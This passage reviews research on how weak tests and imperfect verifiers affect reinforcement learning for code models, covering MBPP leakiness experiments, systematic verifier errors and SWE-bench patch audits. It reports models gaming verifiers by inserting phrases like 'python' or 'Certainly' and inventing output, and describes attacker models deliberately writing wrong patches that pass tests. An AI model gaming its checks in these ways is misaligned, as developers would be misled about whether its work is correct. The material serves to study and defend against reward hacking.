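| CVeDRL-0.6B | 85.9% | 97.5% | 72.1% |
| CodeRM-8B, an earlier test writer | 32.8% | 97.0% | 72.1% |

Training raised coverage and improved the choice of programs, so the model did not simply learn to write empty checks. But training also taught it to write correct expected values, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. When the researchers replaced the steep curve with a straight line, coverage fell from 97.5% to 94.6%, but they did not report what happened to selection. They acknowledge that the tests still do not reliably distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones, and suggest adding code mutation.

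On MBPP+, tests written by the untrained Qwen3-0.6B reached 90.1% coverage, close to the 92.4% reached by tests from the much larger Qwen3-32B. But using the smaller model's tests to choose among Llama 3 8B's programs gave a correct program 51.0% of the time, compared with 65.4% for the larger model's tests.

CodeRM's result also shows that choosing the best of several programs differs from accepting or rejecting one. Two thirds of CodeRM's tests failed on a correct solution, yet using them to choose programs worked as well as using CVeDRL's. A test with a wrong expected value may fail every candidate and leave their order unchanged. A verifier that requires every test to pass would reject every correct program because of that test.

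### Newly killed mutants as a reward

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MIST-RL*, started from CodeRM-8B and trained it to write tests one after another. The reward for each test depends on the tests before it:

- A test that fails on the correct solution earns a penalty, and the suite ends there.
- A test that passes but kills no new mutant earns a penalty that grows with the number of tests already written.
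- A test that kills new mutants earns a reward for each of them, with more for mutants in complicated code, plus a small bonus for specific assertions.

The four shipping tests from the first section kill all eight mutants. If the model then added the test f(30) = 5, the reward would penalize it for redundancy, which is judged only by the mutants, even though this test exposes the program that gives free delivery at 30.

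Training raised the share of mutants killed on HumanEval+ by 28.5 percentage points, with 19% fewer tests per suite. Zhu and colleagues then used the tests to choose among 10 or 20 programs that Llama 3 8B had written for each of the 164 problems. They report percentages, which convert to these numbers of problems:

| Source of the tests | Mutants killed | Correct program chosen from 10 | Correct program chosen from 20 |
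|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRM-8B | 45.5% | 75 | 101 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.7% | 73 | 91 |
| MIST-RL | 74.0% | 80 | 103 |
| A perfect choice | – | 115 | 123 |

The 28.5-point gain in mutation score improved selection by 3.05 points (five problems) with 10 programs and by 1.2 points (two problems) with 20. Qwen3-14B's tests killed more mutants than CodeRM's but were worse at selecting programs, especially from 20. With 10 programs, perfect selection would have solved 35 more problems than MIST-RL did, so a much larger gain was possible.

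Some of the new tests were clearly better. One task, for example, is to decide whether a list can be sorted by moving items from its end to its front. CodeRM's tests missed a mutant that skipped the case where a single move is enough, while MIST-RL wrote a test with the list [2, 1] that catches it. But Llama's wrong programs evidently contained many errors that the mutants did not reproduce or that CodeRM's tests already caught.

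### A mutation score without coverage

Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, had the model write the whole suite at once and scored it as

q = 0.2 × (share of tests that pass on the reference) + 0.8 × (mutation score).

They gave coverage no weight because they consider it a weaker measure than the mutation score and easy to exploit with empty assertions. Their formula gives the two empty shipping tests 0.2 points, all for passing on the reference. With the correct expected values, the same two tests kill five of the eight mutants and score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.7.

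The model writes eight suites for each function. A suite gets a bonus if none of the other seven beats it on quality or size without doing worse on the other measure. The training method also gives extra credit to the first test to kill each mutant, so the model can learn which tests in a suite were useful.

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on about 10,500 library functions and evaluated it on other functions. They also ran the tests on wrong programs that people had submitted to programming contests, which is closer to what a verifier has to do. All figures use at most the first five tests:

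| Training | Mutants killed, library functions | Branch coverage, library functions | Wrong contest submissions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5% | 20.5% | 11.6% |
| The score q only | 18.9% | 28.7% | 10.0% |
| MIST-RL's method | 31.3% | 45.9% | 32.4% |
| Ockhamareto | 49.9% | 62.7% | 44.6% |

Here a much higher mutation score did go with better rejection of real wrong programs. The improvement depended on how the training assigned credit, because rewarding q alone raised the mutation score slightly and did not improve rejection. Branch coverage rose along with the mutation score even though the training didn't reward it, so these four rows can't show which measure better predicts rejection.

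The suites would still make poor verifiers for contest problems. They accepted more than half of the wrong submissions, and only 61.5% of Ockhamareto's tests passed on the correct solution. A developer with a reference solution could discard the failing tests, but would still lack the tests needed to reject those wrong submissions.

### Mutating the model's own patch

MIST-RL and Ockhamareto mutate a correct solution. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead mutated the patches of a coding agent, which they trained to write both a patch for a software bug and a test for the patch. Some mutants came from fixed rules, such as shifting a boundary, and others from a separate language model. A mutant counted as wrong if it failed the benchmark's own tests. The set S of wrong programs contains these mutants and wrong patches from the agent's other attempts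 at the same bug.

The agent's test earns

v = (share of S rejected) + 0.5 if it rejects all of S + h,

where h is −0.5 if the test accepts a wrong patch by the agent, −0.25 if it rejects a correct one, and 0 otherwise. The total reward adds 3 points for a correct patch and smaller amounts for how the agent worked. A correct patch always earns more than a wrong one, so the agent cannot profit from writing a bad patch that is easy to test.

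To compare tests fairly, Mohsin and colleagues ran them on a fixed collection of correct and wrong repairs:

| Training | Wrong repairs rejected | Correct repairs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 68.0% |
| Imitating selected repair attempts | 73.0% | 72.0% |
| Then rewarding only correct patches | 78.0% | 74.0% |
| Then using the full reward | 87.4% | 80.0% |

The full reward cut the false acceptance rate from 27.0% to 12.6% without making the tests reject more correct repairs. The median test contained no assertions before training and 11 afterwards. Keeping the original model's patches but replacing its tests with the trained model's raised the share of bugs solved from 31.9% to 36.5%.

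This is the clearest evidence that mutants can teach a model to reject wrong programs, but the tests were also better at rejecting mutants than at rejecting ordinary mistakes. A separate evaluation divides the wrong repairs by origin:

| Origin of the wrong repairs | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Mutation rules used in training | 91.0% |
| Mutation rules not used in training | 84.0% |
| A mutant-writing model not used in training | 79.0% |
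| Ordinary wrong repairs from independent sources | 74.0% |

The false acceptance rate was 26% for the ordinary wrong repairs, almost three times the 9% estimated from the familiar mutants. Rejecting every mutant in a sample gives an upper bound on the survival rate, by the same formula as for differential testing. That bound applies only to mutants from the same source, so a larger sample of mutants does not narrow the gap between the two rates.

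### Rewarding tests that expose the model's current errors

A model's own wrong programs can also replace mutants. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write both programs and tests. At first, a test earns 1 point if its expected output agrees with the reference solution. Once about 75% of the tests meet this condition, a test earns the point only if a wrong program that the model wrote in recent training steps also fails it. A small model trained with the stricter reward from the start earned almost nothing for a long time.

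The table gives the percentage of problems solved by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in a single attempt, and after using its own tests to choose among 16 programs on TACO or 32 on LiveCodeBench:

| Training | TACO, single attempt | TACO, with selection | LiveCodeBench, single attempt | LiveCodeBench, with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 18.7 | 28.6 | 43.0 |
| Imitating a fixed set of programs and tests | 18.9 | 27.3 | 32.1 | 44.7 |
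| The two-stage method | 24.1 | 35.4 | 37.0 | 48.8 |

On TACO, using the model's tests to select programs added 4 points before training and 11 after the two-stage method, which suggests that the tests improved. On LiveCodeBench, selection added 14 points before training and 12 after, so most of the improvement there came from better programs. But the trained model's tests also helped choose among programs from stronger models, and did so better than those models' own tests. Xu and colleagues did not compare their reward with one based on mutants.

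This reward comes closer than a mutation score to measuring how many of the policy's wrong programs a test would reject, and it adapts as the policy's errors change. However, it requires a test suite that already works. A program counts as wrong only if it fails the dataset's own tests, so the model gets no reward for exposing a wrong program that passes them.

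## Training on weak and strong tests: a controlled experiment on MBPP

The four contest experiments described earlier could not show how much harm false acceptances do in reinforcement learning, because the stronger tests generally also made fewer false rejections. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors in this kind of training. One of them, an experiment on the short Python tasks of MBPP, comes closer to measuring that harm because its two arms differ only in their tests.

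### How a test verdict becomes a reward

The simplest reward for code is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 if it fails any.

The MBPP experiment used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several programs that the model has written for the same task. If program i gets reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group).

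Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and programs with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model writes eight programs. One is correct, one is wrong but passes a weak suite, and the other six fail even the weak suite:

| Program | Advantage with the weak suite | Advantage with a perfect suite |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.73 | +2.65 |
| Wrong, but passes the weak suite | +1.73 | −0.38 |
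| Each of the other six | −0.58 | −0.38 |

With the weak suite, training encourages the wrong program as much as the correct one. If the group contained no correct program, the wrong one would get an advantage of +2.65 and be the only program that training encouraged. If all eight programs pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

### Two suites for the same 250 tasks

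The researcher trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks. In one arm, the model earned the reward when its program passed the original tests, about three per task. In the other, the program had to pass the tests that MBPP+ adds, about 105 per task. Both arms had five runs of 400 steps and used the same tasks, random seeds and amount of computation. The researcher then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Llama 3.2 1B.

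The researcher compared the trained models on 128 other MBPP tasks and the 164 HumanEval+ tasks, using the added tests for both arms. Under a criterion the researcher registered in advance, weak tests would count as harmless on average if they lowered scores on these held-out tasks by less than 1.5 percentage points and their false acceptances did not increase during training.

Before any training, the untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task, and the researcher ran both suites on them. The leakiness of a task is

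(programs that pass the weak tests but fail the strong ones) / (programs that pass the weak tests).

If 10 of the 16 programs pass the weak tests and 3 of those fail the strong ones, the leakiness is 30%. Across all tasks combined, it was 15.3%.

Leakiness estimates the share of accepted programs that are wrong, as judged by the strong tests. This differs from the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong programs that the weak tests accept. If a better model solved the same task in 15 of 16 attempts and its one wrong program passed the weak tests, leakiness would be only 6%, although the weak tests would have accepted every wrong program. In practice, leakiness scores were fairly similar for the three small models, with pairwise correlations of 0.69 to 0.75.

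### Where the reward went

During training on the weak tests, some rewarded programs failed the strong tests. Leakiness predicted which tasks these would come from:

| | Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between a task's leakiness and the share of its rewarded programs that failed the strong tests | 0.80 (0.74 to 0.85) | 0.81 (0.76 to 0.86) | 0.70 (0.62 to 0.77) |
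| The same, for tasks with leakiness above zero | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Difference in that share between leaky tasks and the rest | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |

For the Qwen model, 77 of the 250 tasks were leaky. On those tasks, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the strong tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. The correlation was still 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty, so leakiness was not just a stand-in for difficulty. Repairing only the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of the disputed rewards.

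A leakiness score of zero can be misleading when few of the 16 programs pass the weak tests. Each model had one task with zero leakiness where more than half of the rewarded programs failed the strong tests. On those tasks, only one or four of the 16 programs had passed the weak tests. If four programs pass the weak tests and none of them fails the strong tests, the true leakiness could still be as high as 60%.

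The researcher did not try branch coverage or mutation scores as predictors, so the experiment can't show whether either would have identified the same tasks. Both might have done poorly on such short functions, as they did when used to choose tests for HumanEval.

Computing leakiness requires a stronger check than the test suite being examined, but a developer who had strong tests for every task would normally train on them instead. The score is more useful when the stronger check, such as human review or submission to a contest site, is too slow or expensive to run throughout training.

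### How many of the programs were really wrong

Strong tests can also reject correct programs, so the researcher audited all 2,821 programs from the Qwen runs that were rewarded but failed the strong tests. The audit confirmed that 1,342 (47.6%) were wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because many of the programs come from the same few tasks. The figures for DeepSeek-Coder and Llama were 45.4% and 62.8%, though the audit of Llama's programs was the least thorough.

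The other half had several causes:

- **A wrong reference solution.** One task asks for the longest run of capital letters in a text. The reference kept the length of the latest run instead of the longest, so 48 of the 102 added tests expected wrong answers.
- **Inputs that break the rules.** The task of adding up squares requires a whole number, but three of its tests used decimal numbers such as 1000000.0, on which correct programs could crash.
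- **An unstated rule.** One task is to drop names that begin with a lowercase letter. The reference also dropped names with capitals later on, and 38 of the 111 added tests depended on this.
- **Running time.** Some programs gave correct results but were too slow for the largest inputs.

The researcher first estimated that 69% of the programs were wrong, then lowered the estimate to 60% and later 48% as they found more faulty tests. Anyone who trusted the strong tests without checking them would have overestimated the number of wrong programs by about a factor of two.

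The strong-test arm had fewer false acceptances, but faults in the strong tests caused some additional false rejections, so the main comparison does not isolate the effect of false acceptances. If those false rejections worsened the strong-test arm's results, the comparison could understate the harm from the weak tests.

### More reward, almost the same ability

The model trained on weak tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward than the model trained on strong tests, but scored only 0.20 points lower on the held-out tasks. The 90% interval for this difference runs from −0.42 to 0.74 points, and the one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.75, half the margin of 1.5. Five other ways of calculating the bound gave values between 0.70 and 1.07.

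The weak-test model's extra training reward came from wrong programs and from correct programs that the strong tests rejected. A developer who watched only the training reward would have thought this model was clearly better.

The small difference in ability is only partly reassuring, because training improved the models only slightly. Both arms gained between 2.3 and 2.9 points on MBPP and about 1.6 on HumanEval+, or roughly 2 points over all the held-out tasks. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain, and the margin of 1.5 points was about three quarters of it. The experiment rules out a large absolute loss, but not the loss of a substantial part of the gain from training.

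The average may also hide harm on particular tasks. On the 47 held-out MBPP tasks with leakiness above zero, the strong-test model did 1.60 points better (90% interval 0.37 to 2.82), and on the other 81 there was almost no difference. This is weak evidence of harm because the researcher chose the comparison after seeing the data, five tasks accounted for 60% of the gap, and the difference with DeepSeek-Coder was 1.39 points in the opposite direction.

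### Selecting old errors or teaching new ones

Training on weak tests could have made wrong programs more common, because in some groups it rewarded only programs that failed the strong tests. Depending on the model, this happened in 12% to 14% of the groups in which at least one program passed the weak tests.

Even so, their share of the rewarded programs barely changed. For Qwen it was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the range of chance. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek-Coder. One reason may be that when a group contains both a correct program and an accepted wrong one, both get the same advantage, so training does not directly favour either.

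The researcher also checked whether the models made these errors before training. Eleven tasks each had a characteristic wrong output that kept earning rewards. The researcher had the untrained models write new programs for these tasks and examined those that passed the weak tests but failed the strong ones. On 9 of the 11 tasks, the characteristic output was at least as common among these programs as after training (7 and 10 tasks under two other ways of averaging). The weak tests had apparently let through mistakes that the models already made.

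The wrong programs also varied rather than converging on one text that always worked. On the task with the most verified wrong programs, all 55 were different. A search for signs of programs written to trick the tests found none.

To test whether exploitation needed more time, the researcher trained DeepSeek-Coder and Llama again for 800 steps, with three runs per arm. The share of groups in which every passing program failed the strong tests did not grow in either model. This is fairly strong evidence for DeepSeek-Coder, because the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. For Llama, the experiment would probably have missed a rise of four points over the whole run. Both models trained on the same 250 tasks as before, so the longer run provides no evidence about other tasks.

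Models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters may be unable to find exploits that a larger model would, and 400 or even 800 training steps may be too few for a rare exploit to become common. MBPP programs are also short, which leaves less room for exploits than a task in which a model can edit many files.

Mistakes by larger models may also be harder to recognise. The researcher asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, to judge programs by reading them without running them. It rated a correct program above a randomly chosen false acceptance by one of the small models about 89% of the time, but only 62% of the time when it had written the programs itself. The two sets of programs differed in other ways, so the size of the model that wrote them may not be the only cause.

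### Why random errors do less damage

A test suite usually gives the same result every time it runs on the same program. Many studies of imperfect rewards have instead used random errors, which change from one attempt to the next.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP tasks and corrupted the results of the original tests. In their main experiment, they reversed every test result for a task's whole group of programs with probability p, making a new random draw each time the task came up. Without errors, the trained model scored 0.890 on 90 validation tasks, where 1 means every program passes every test. Training with errors gave scores within 1 point of this at every p they tried up to 20%, about 2 points lower at 30%, and sharply lower at 40%. These losses are uncertain, since the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of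 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

The arithmetic explains why the model could still learn. Reversing all the rewards in a group changes each advantage from A to −A, so the average advantage is

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

With p = 20%, this is 0.6A, so over many groups training still pushes in the right direction, but more weakly. At p = 50%, the average is zero. The formula is approximate in practice because training algorithms limit the size of each update.

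How errors are distributed within a group also matters. At a 10% error rate, reversing whole groups lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.891, while reversing individual test results lowered it to 0.854, though the latter figure comes from only two runs. Individual errors can change which program in a group looks best.

A verifier's errors do not average out over training if it always accepts the same kind of mistake. Suppose a model makes ten kinds of mistake on a task, all equally common. One verifier accepts any wrong program with a probability of 10%, independently each time. Another always accepts one kind of mistake and always rejects the other nine. Both start with a false acceptance rate of 10%. With the random verifier, every kind of wrong program receives far less reward on average than a correct one, so all ten should become rarer. With the fixed verifier, nine kinds become rarer,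 but the tenth receives as much reward as a correct program, however long training continues. Once the other nine have gone, all of the model's remaining mistakes are of the tenth kind, so the false acceptance rate is 100%.

The same point follows from a formula that Gupta and Joshi use for random errors. If a is the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate, the difference in average reward between correct and wrong programs is

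J = (1 − r) − a.

In theory, a model learns if J is above zero, stops learning at zero and gets worse below it. The random verifier in the example has J = 0.9 for every kind of mistake. The fixed verifier has the same J on average, but its J is 1 for nine kinds and 0 for the tenth.

Verifiers for mathematics also make errors that cluster. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.53 between the errors on different answers to the same question. With respect to these errors, a group of eight answers is equivalent to about 8/(1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7 independent ones. Gupta and Joshi note that some of this correlation may reflect differences in difficulty between questions.

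### When one habit fools the verifier everywhere

The wrong programs in the MBPP experiment persisted but did not take over. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, show that systematic errors can do much more damage. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a perfect verifier is easy to write, and then added different errors to it. The table gives the percentage of new sums that each model answered correctly in a single attempt after 500 steps:

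| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No error | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
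| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, although random rejections still lowered OLMo's score by 13.5 points after 500 steps. Rejecting a particular format did little harm, because the models learned to avoid it. Systematic false acceptances did far more damage, and took two forms.

When the verifier accepted near misses, the models improved at first and then stopped. By about step 50 it was accepting almost every wrong answer, so nearly all the answers in a group had the same reward and the models had little left to learn from. "Certainly" had a similar effect, because a model can begin with the word and still do the sum correctly.

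With "python", performance collapsed because the models learned to write Python-like code and then invent its output, which produced wrong results.

The outcome depended on how often the untrained model used a phrase and whether the phrase was more common in correct answers. OLMo used "to the result" in 12% of its answers, more often in correct ones, and reached 68% when the verifier accepted any answer containing the phrase. "Reason step by" was about as common but appeared more often in wrong answers, and OLMo fell to 2%. "Let me verify" was also more common in wrong answers, but OLMo used it in only 6% of its answers. The phrase became rarer during training, and OLMo still reached 89%.

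The initial error rate predicted these results poorly. A verifier that accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it, initially accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted near misses on both sides, but it led to worse results.

A habit also has to fool the verifier reliably for performance to collapse completely. When "python" worked only 80% of the time, performance no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models did not exploit it at all. A 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo showed the same pattern, so the collapse was not limited to small models.

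These results are compatible with the MBPP experiment. The answer "python" was rewarded on every sum, so each reward reinforced a habit that would be rewarded again on the next question. A wrong way of finding the longest run of capital letters is not rewarded on most other programming tasks, so training has fewer chances to turn it into a habit. The weak checks that GenProg exploited were closer to the "python" case, because a model trained with libtiff's test scripts could learn to make the program exit without reporting an error, whatever the bug.

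A leakiness score might not reveal such a habit early enough. If an exploit appears in one in a thousand of the untrained model's programs, 4,000 samples over 250 tasks would include about four examples. These would hardly change the scores, but training could then make the exploit common. Gupta and Joshi similarly warn that audits of fixed outputs may understate how often a policy finds exploitable errors, though they add that nobody has measured this directly during training.

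Plesner and colleagues saw a possible case of this with code. They replaced the tests with a verifier, a language model that predicted whether each program would pass them. With a 4-billion-parameter verifier, the reward kept rising while the real score fell from a peak of 0.704 to 0.652. With a larger verifier, the real score peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 when they used the tests. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers did not establish what the trained model had learned to exploit.

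Occasionally using a better verifier can help. In the experiments on sums, using the perfect verifier at every tenth step was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. Preventing the collapse from "python" required using it at every second step, and even then most models kept the behavior and learned to combine it with correct answers. A developer with a slow but thorough test suite could try running it at only some training steps, although Egashira and colleagues tested this approach only on arithmetic.

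### A larger difference on repository tasks

Stronger tests made more difference on larger programming tasks. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to fix bugs in real software projects, once with the original tests and once with strengthened tests for the same 4,889 tasks. After 200 steps, the model trained on strengthened tests solved 59.1% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. The model trained on the original tests never scored above 55.5% in its first 350 steps.

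As in the MBPP experiment, the weaker tests made training progress look better than it was. By step 250, the model trained on them passed the tests in all eight attempts on 40.9% of its tasks, compared with 29.0% for the model trained on the stronger tests.

The larger gap in ability may be due to how the researchers chose the tasks. For every task, they had already found a plausible wrong patch that passed the original tests, whereas fewer than a third of the MBPP tasks were leaky for the Qwen model. The model was also larger and the tasks longer, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences mattered. Most of the paper's comparisons use a single run per arm, so part of the gap may also be due to chance.

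## Repository repair tasks: auditing SWE-bench and training data

SWE-bench measures whether a model can repair code in a whole software project, and developers also train models on tasks built the same way. Each task starts from an issue, a bug report or request that the maintainers of an open-source Python project have already dealt with. The model gets the issue text and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests, and has to write a patch.

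The maintainers' fix serves as the reference patch, and the tests come from the same change to the project. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that a patch has to pass two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch, so they check that a patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass before and after the fix, so they check that a patch hasn't broken anything else. If the issue were that the shipping function charges for delivery on orders of exactly 50, f(50) = 0 would be a fail-to-pass test, and f(60) = 0 and f(20) = 5 would be pass-to-pass tests. A patch that wrongly gave free delivery from 45 upwards would pass all three.

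The maintainers wrote these tests to check one specific fix, not to judge any patch a model might write. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers mainly looked for unclear issue descriptions and tests that reject correct patches, so tests that accept wrong patches could remain.

### Comparing accepted patches with the reference

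Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined 877 patches, written by three coding agents, that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the maintainers changed along with their fix. When the researchers ran all of each project's existing test files, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed.

The researchers then used differential testing to look for errors that no existing test would catch. Their tool, PatchDiff, prompts a language model with the reference patch, the agent's patch and the relevant code to generate tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. The tests target functions that the maintainers' own tests call directly, because developers usually have definite expectations about how those functions should behave. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times with each patch to filter out unreliable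 tests.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). On a subset of 133 patches, it distinguished 56 from the reference, while two tools that generate tests to raise coverage distinguished none. This is weak evidence against coverage, because the two tools produced tests for only 3 and 40 of the patches.

A patch can behave differently from the reference and still be correct. The researchers inspected 77 of the 260 patches by hand and judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct. For the other 51, neither the issue nor the project's code settled which behaviour was right. One issue, for example, was a request to fix an error in saving a figure, but it did not specify whether a certain part of the figure should still be available after reloading.

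From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of the accepted patches were wrong, counting none of the undecidable patches as wrong. Counting all of them would raise the estimate to about 31%, so most of the uncertainty comes from the wording of the issues rather than the size of the sample.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also compared agents' patches with the reference. Their tool has GPT-4o find where a new test belongs in a project's test files and write it. If the two patches give different results, two of the researchers check the case by hand. In one issue, a curve-fitting function needed to handle missing data. The benchmark's test had values missing from both variables, while the new test had values missing from only one.

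UTBoost identified 26 of the 500 tasks as having insufficient tests. Agents had submitted 584 accepted patches for these tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. This percentage applies only to the 26 tasks, which the researchers had selected for having weak tests.

They also found that the program that reads the test results could mistake a comment for the name of a test when a log entry ran over two lines. Correcting this fault changed the list of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks and exposed 79 wrong patches that had been accepted, almost as many as they had traced to missing tests.

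### Looking for errors in each patch

An auditor who writes tests before seeing any patches has to guess where they will go wrong. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, instead had an agent based on GPT-5.5 examine each accepted patch in turn:

1. The agent breaks the task description into separate requirements and notes which of them the existing tests check.
2. It looks for suspicious parts of the patch. Branch coverage helps it find new code that the tests never run, and mutation testing helps it find behaviour that they don't constrain.
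3. For each suspected error, it writes a test that must fail on the patch and pass on the reference solution.
4. A second agent, which doesn't rely on the reference, judges whether the description really requires what the test checks.

The last step addresses the problem that left 51 of PatchDiff's cases undecided. A reference solution includes arbitrary details that the description doesn't specify, such as the wording of an error message, and a correct patch may differ in those details. TestJack therefore uses the description to choose what to test and the reference only to confirm the expected result.

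Yao and colleagues applied this to 4,487 accepted patches and other solutions from five benchmarks, and refuted 1,545 of them (34.4%). The last column here is not in their paper. It divides the refuted attempts by all wrong attempts, on the assumption that every rejected attempt was wrong and that TestJack found every wrong one among those accepted:

| Benchmark | Attempts | Accepted | Refuted | Refuted, as a share of accepted | Implied false acceptance rate |
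|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1,000 | 805 | 61 | 7.6% | 24% |
| SkillsBench | 85 | 55 | 10 | 18.2% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,462 | 751 | 219 | 29.2% | 24% |
| DeepSWE | 6,236 | 2,848 | 1,240 | 43.5% | 27% |
| SWE-Marathon | 79 | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 23% |

The share of accepted attempts that TestJack refuted varies sevenfold across benchmarks, but the implied false acceptance rates are nearly the same. This follows from the first section's formula, because agents solved most of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, leaving few wrong attempts to accept, whereas most attempts at DeepSWE were wrong. Yao and colleagues point out that the two benchmarks with the highest refuted shares have tests written to avoid weaknesses. By this calculation, those tests are about as strict as the others, and their results look worse because the tasks are harder. DeepSWE also supplied 80% of refuted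 attempts, so the overall figure of 34.4% mostly reflects that benchmark.

A reduced version of TestJack gives some idea of how reliable the verdicts are. It examines up to three attempts per task and runs the resulting tests on all the other accepted attempts. On three of the benchmarks, it refuted 1,863 attempts, but the full audit had refuted only 49% of these. Either the full audit missed many errors or many of the reused tests enforced behavior that the task description left open. Yao and colleagues think unclear descriptions are the main reason for the disagreement.

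### Trying to get wrong patches accepted

These audits examined patches by agents trying to solve the task. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) instead took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and asked a model to write patches that would pass the tests without properly resolving the issue.

The first attacking model, Claude Sonnet 4, got 25 patches accepted on 14 tasks. But 7 of them behaved like the reference patch, so the attacker had in effect fixed the bug. Rajan's original June 2026 version of the paper counted all 14 tasks. The November version compares each accepted patch with the reference, first by text and then by running both on inputs a model chose to expose differences. On three of the tasks, every accepted patch behaved like the reference, so the revised count is 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%). Some of the remaining patches handled only the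 cases in the tests, and others were nearly correct but failed on unusual inputs.

Rajan repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5. The table shows the share of tasks on which the tests accepted a patch that differed from the reference:

| Inputs on which the patches may differ | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any input | 22.4% | 57.8% |
| Only inputs named in the issue | 8.2% | 21.8% |

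The table includes the stricter second row because a patch that differs from the reference on an input nobody mentioned may be a valid alternative, which is the main objection to this kind of audit. A difference on an input from the issue is more likely to be an error. Rajan also read the first attacker's 18 differing patches and labelled those that were clearly not honest fixes. Counting only those gives a rate of 16.3%, which is between the rates in the two rows.

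Both attackers faced the same tests, so each percentage depends on the attacker as well as the tests. Skill is only one reason for the difference, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 had also seen up to 30 lines of the reference patch. Without those lines, its rate fell from 57.8% to 32.0%.

The number of attempts also matters, because a task counts as soon as one wrong patch passes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28 tasks in its first run and on 35 in at least one of three runs. An attacker with a 10% chance of success in each run has a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent runs, and an 88% chance in twenty. A published rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which model was the attacker, what information it had and how many attempts it made.

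The rate of successful attacks counts tasks, not wrong programs, so it isn't a false acceptance rate either. A suite that accepts one of the attacker's wrong patches and rejects a hundred others counts the same as one that accepts them all. Ordinary agents also don't set out to write wrong patches. A policy under training is somewhere between an ordinary agent and an attacker, since it usually hasn't seen the reference but gets the reward for any patch that passes.

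The sample is small and comes from only two of the benchmark's 12 projects. For 11 tasks out of 49, the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 36%.

Rajan also checked whether models score better on tasks with exploitable tests. Across 134 submissions to the benchmark, models passed the 28 tasks from the first run 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks that people had rated equally difficult. The gap was nearly as large, at 27.1 points, for the 32 tasks on which the same attacker had got any patch accepted, right or wrong, which included all 28. Most of the gap may therefore arise because some tasks are easier to pass by any means, including a correct patch. Combining the three runs gave some evidence that weak tests have an additional effect, which Rajan describes as real but modest.

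### Accepted patches in training data

To see how often wrong patches earn a reward in practice, Rajan examined data that developers have used for training. The data came from SWE-smith, a collection of repair tasks whose creators published records of attempts, called trajectories, for training a model by imitation. Every patch in these trajectories had passed its tests.

In a first group of 873 trajectories, 19.4% of the patches differed from the reference on an input named in the issue. After further review by language models, Rajan counted 60 patches (6.9%) as wrong. A second pass over the remaining trajectories brought the total to 324 out of 5,016, or 6.5%.

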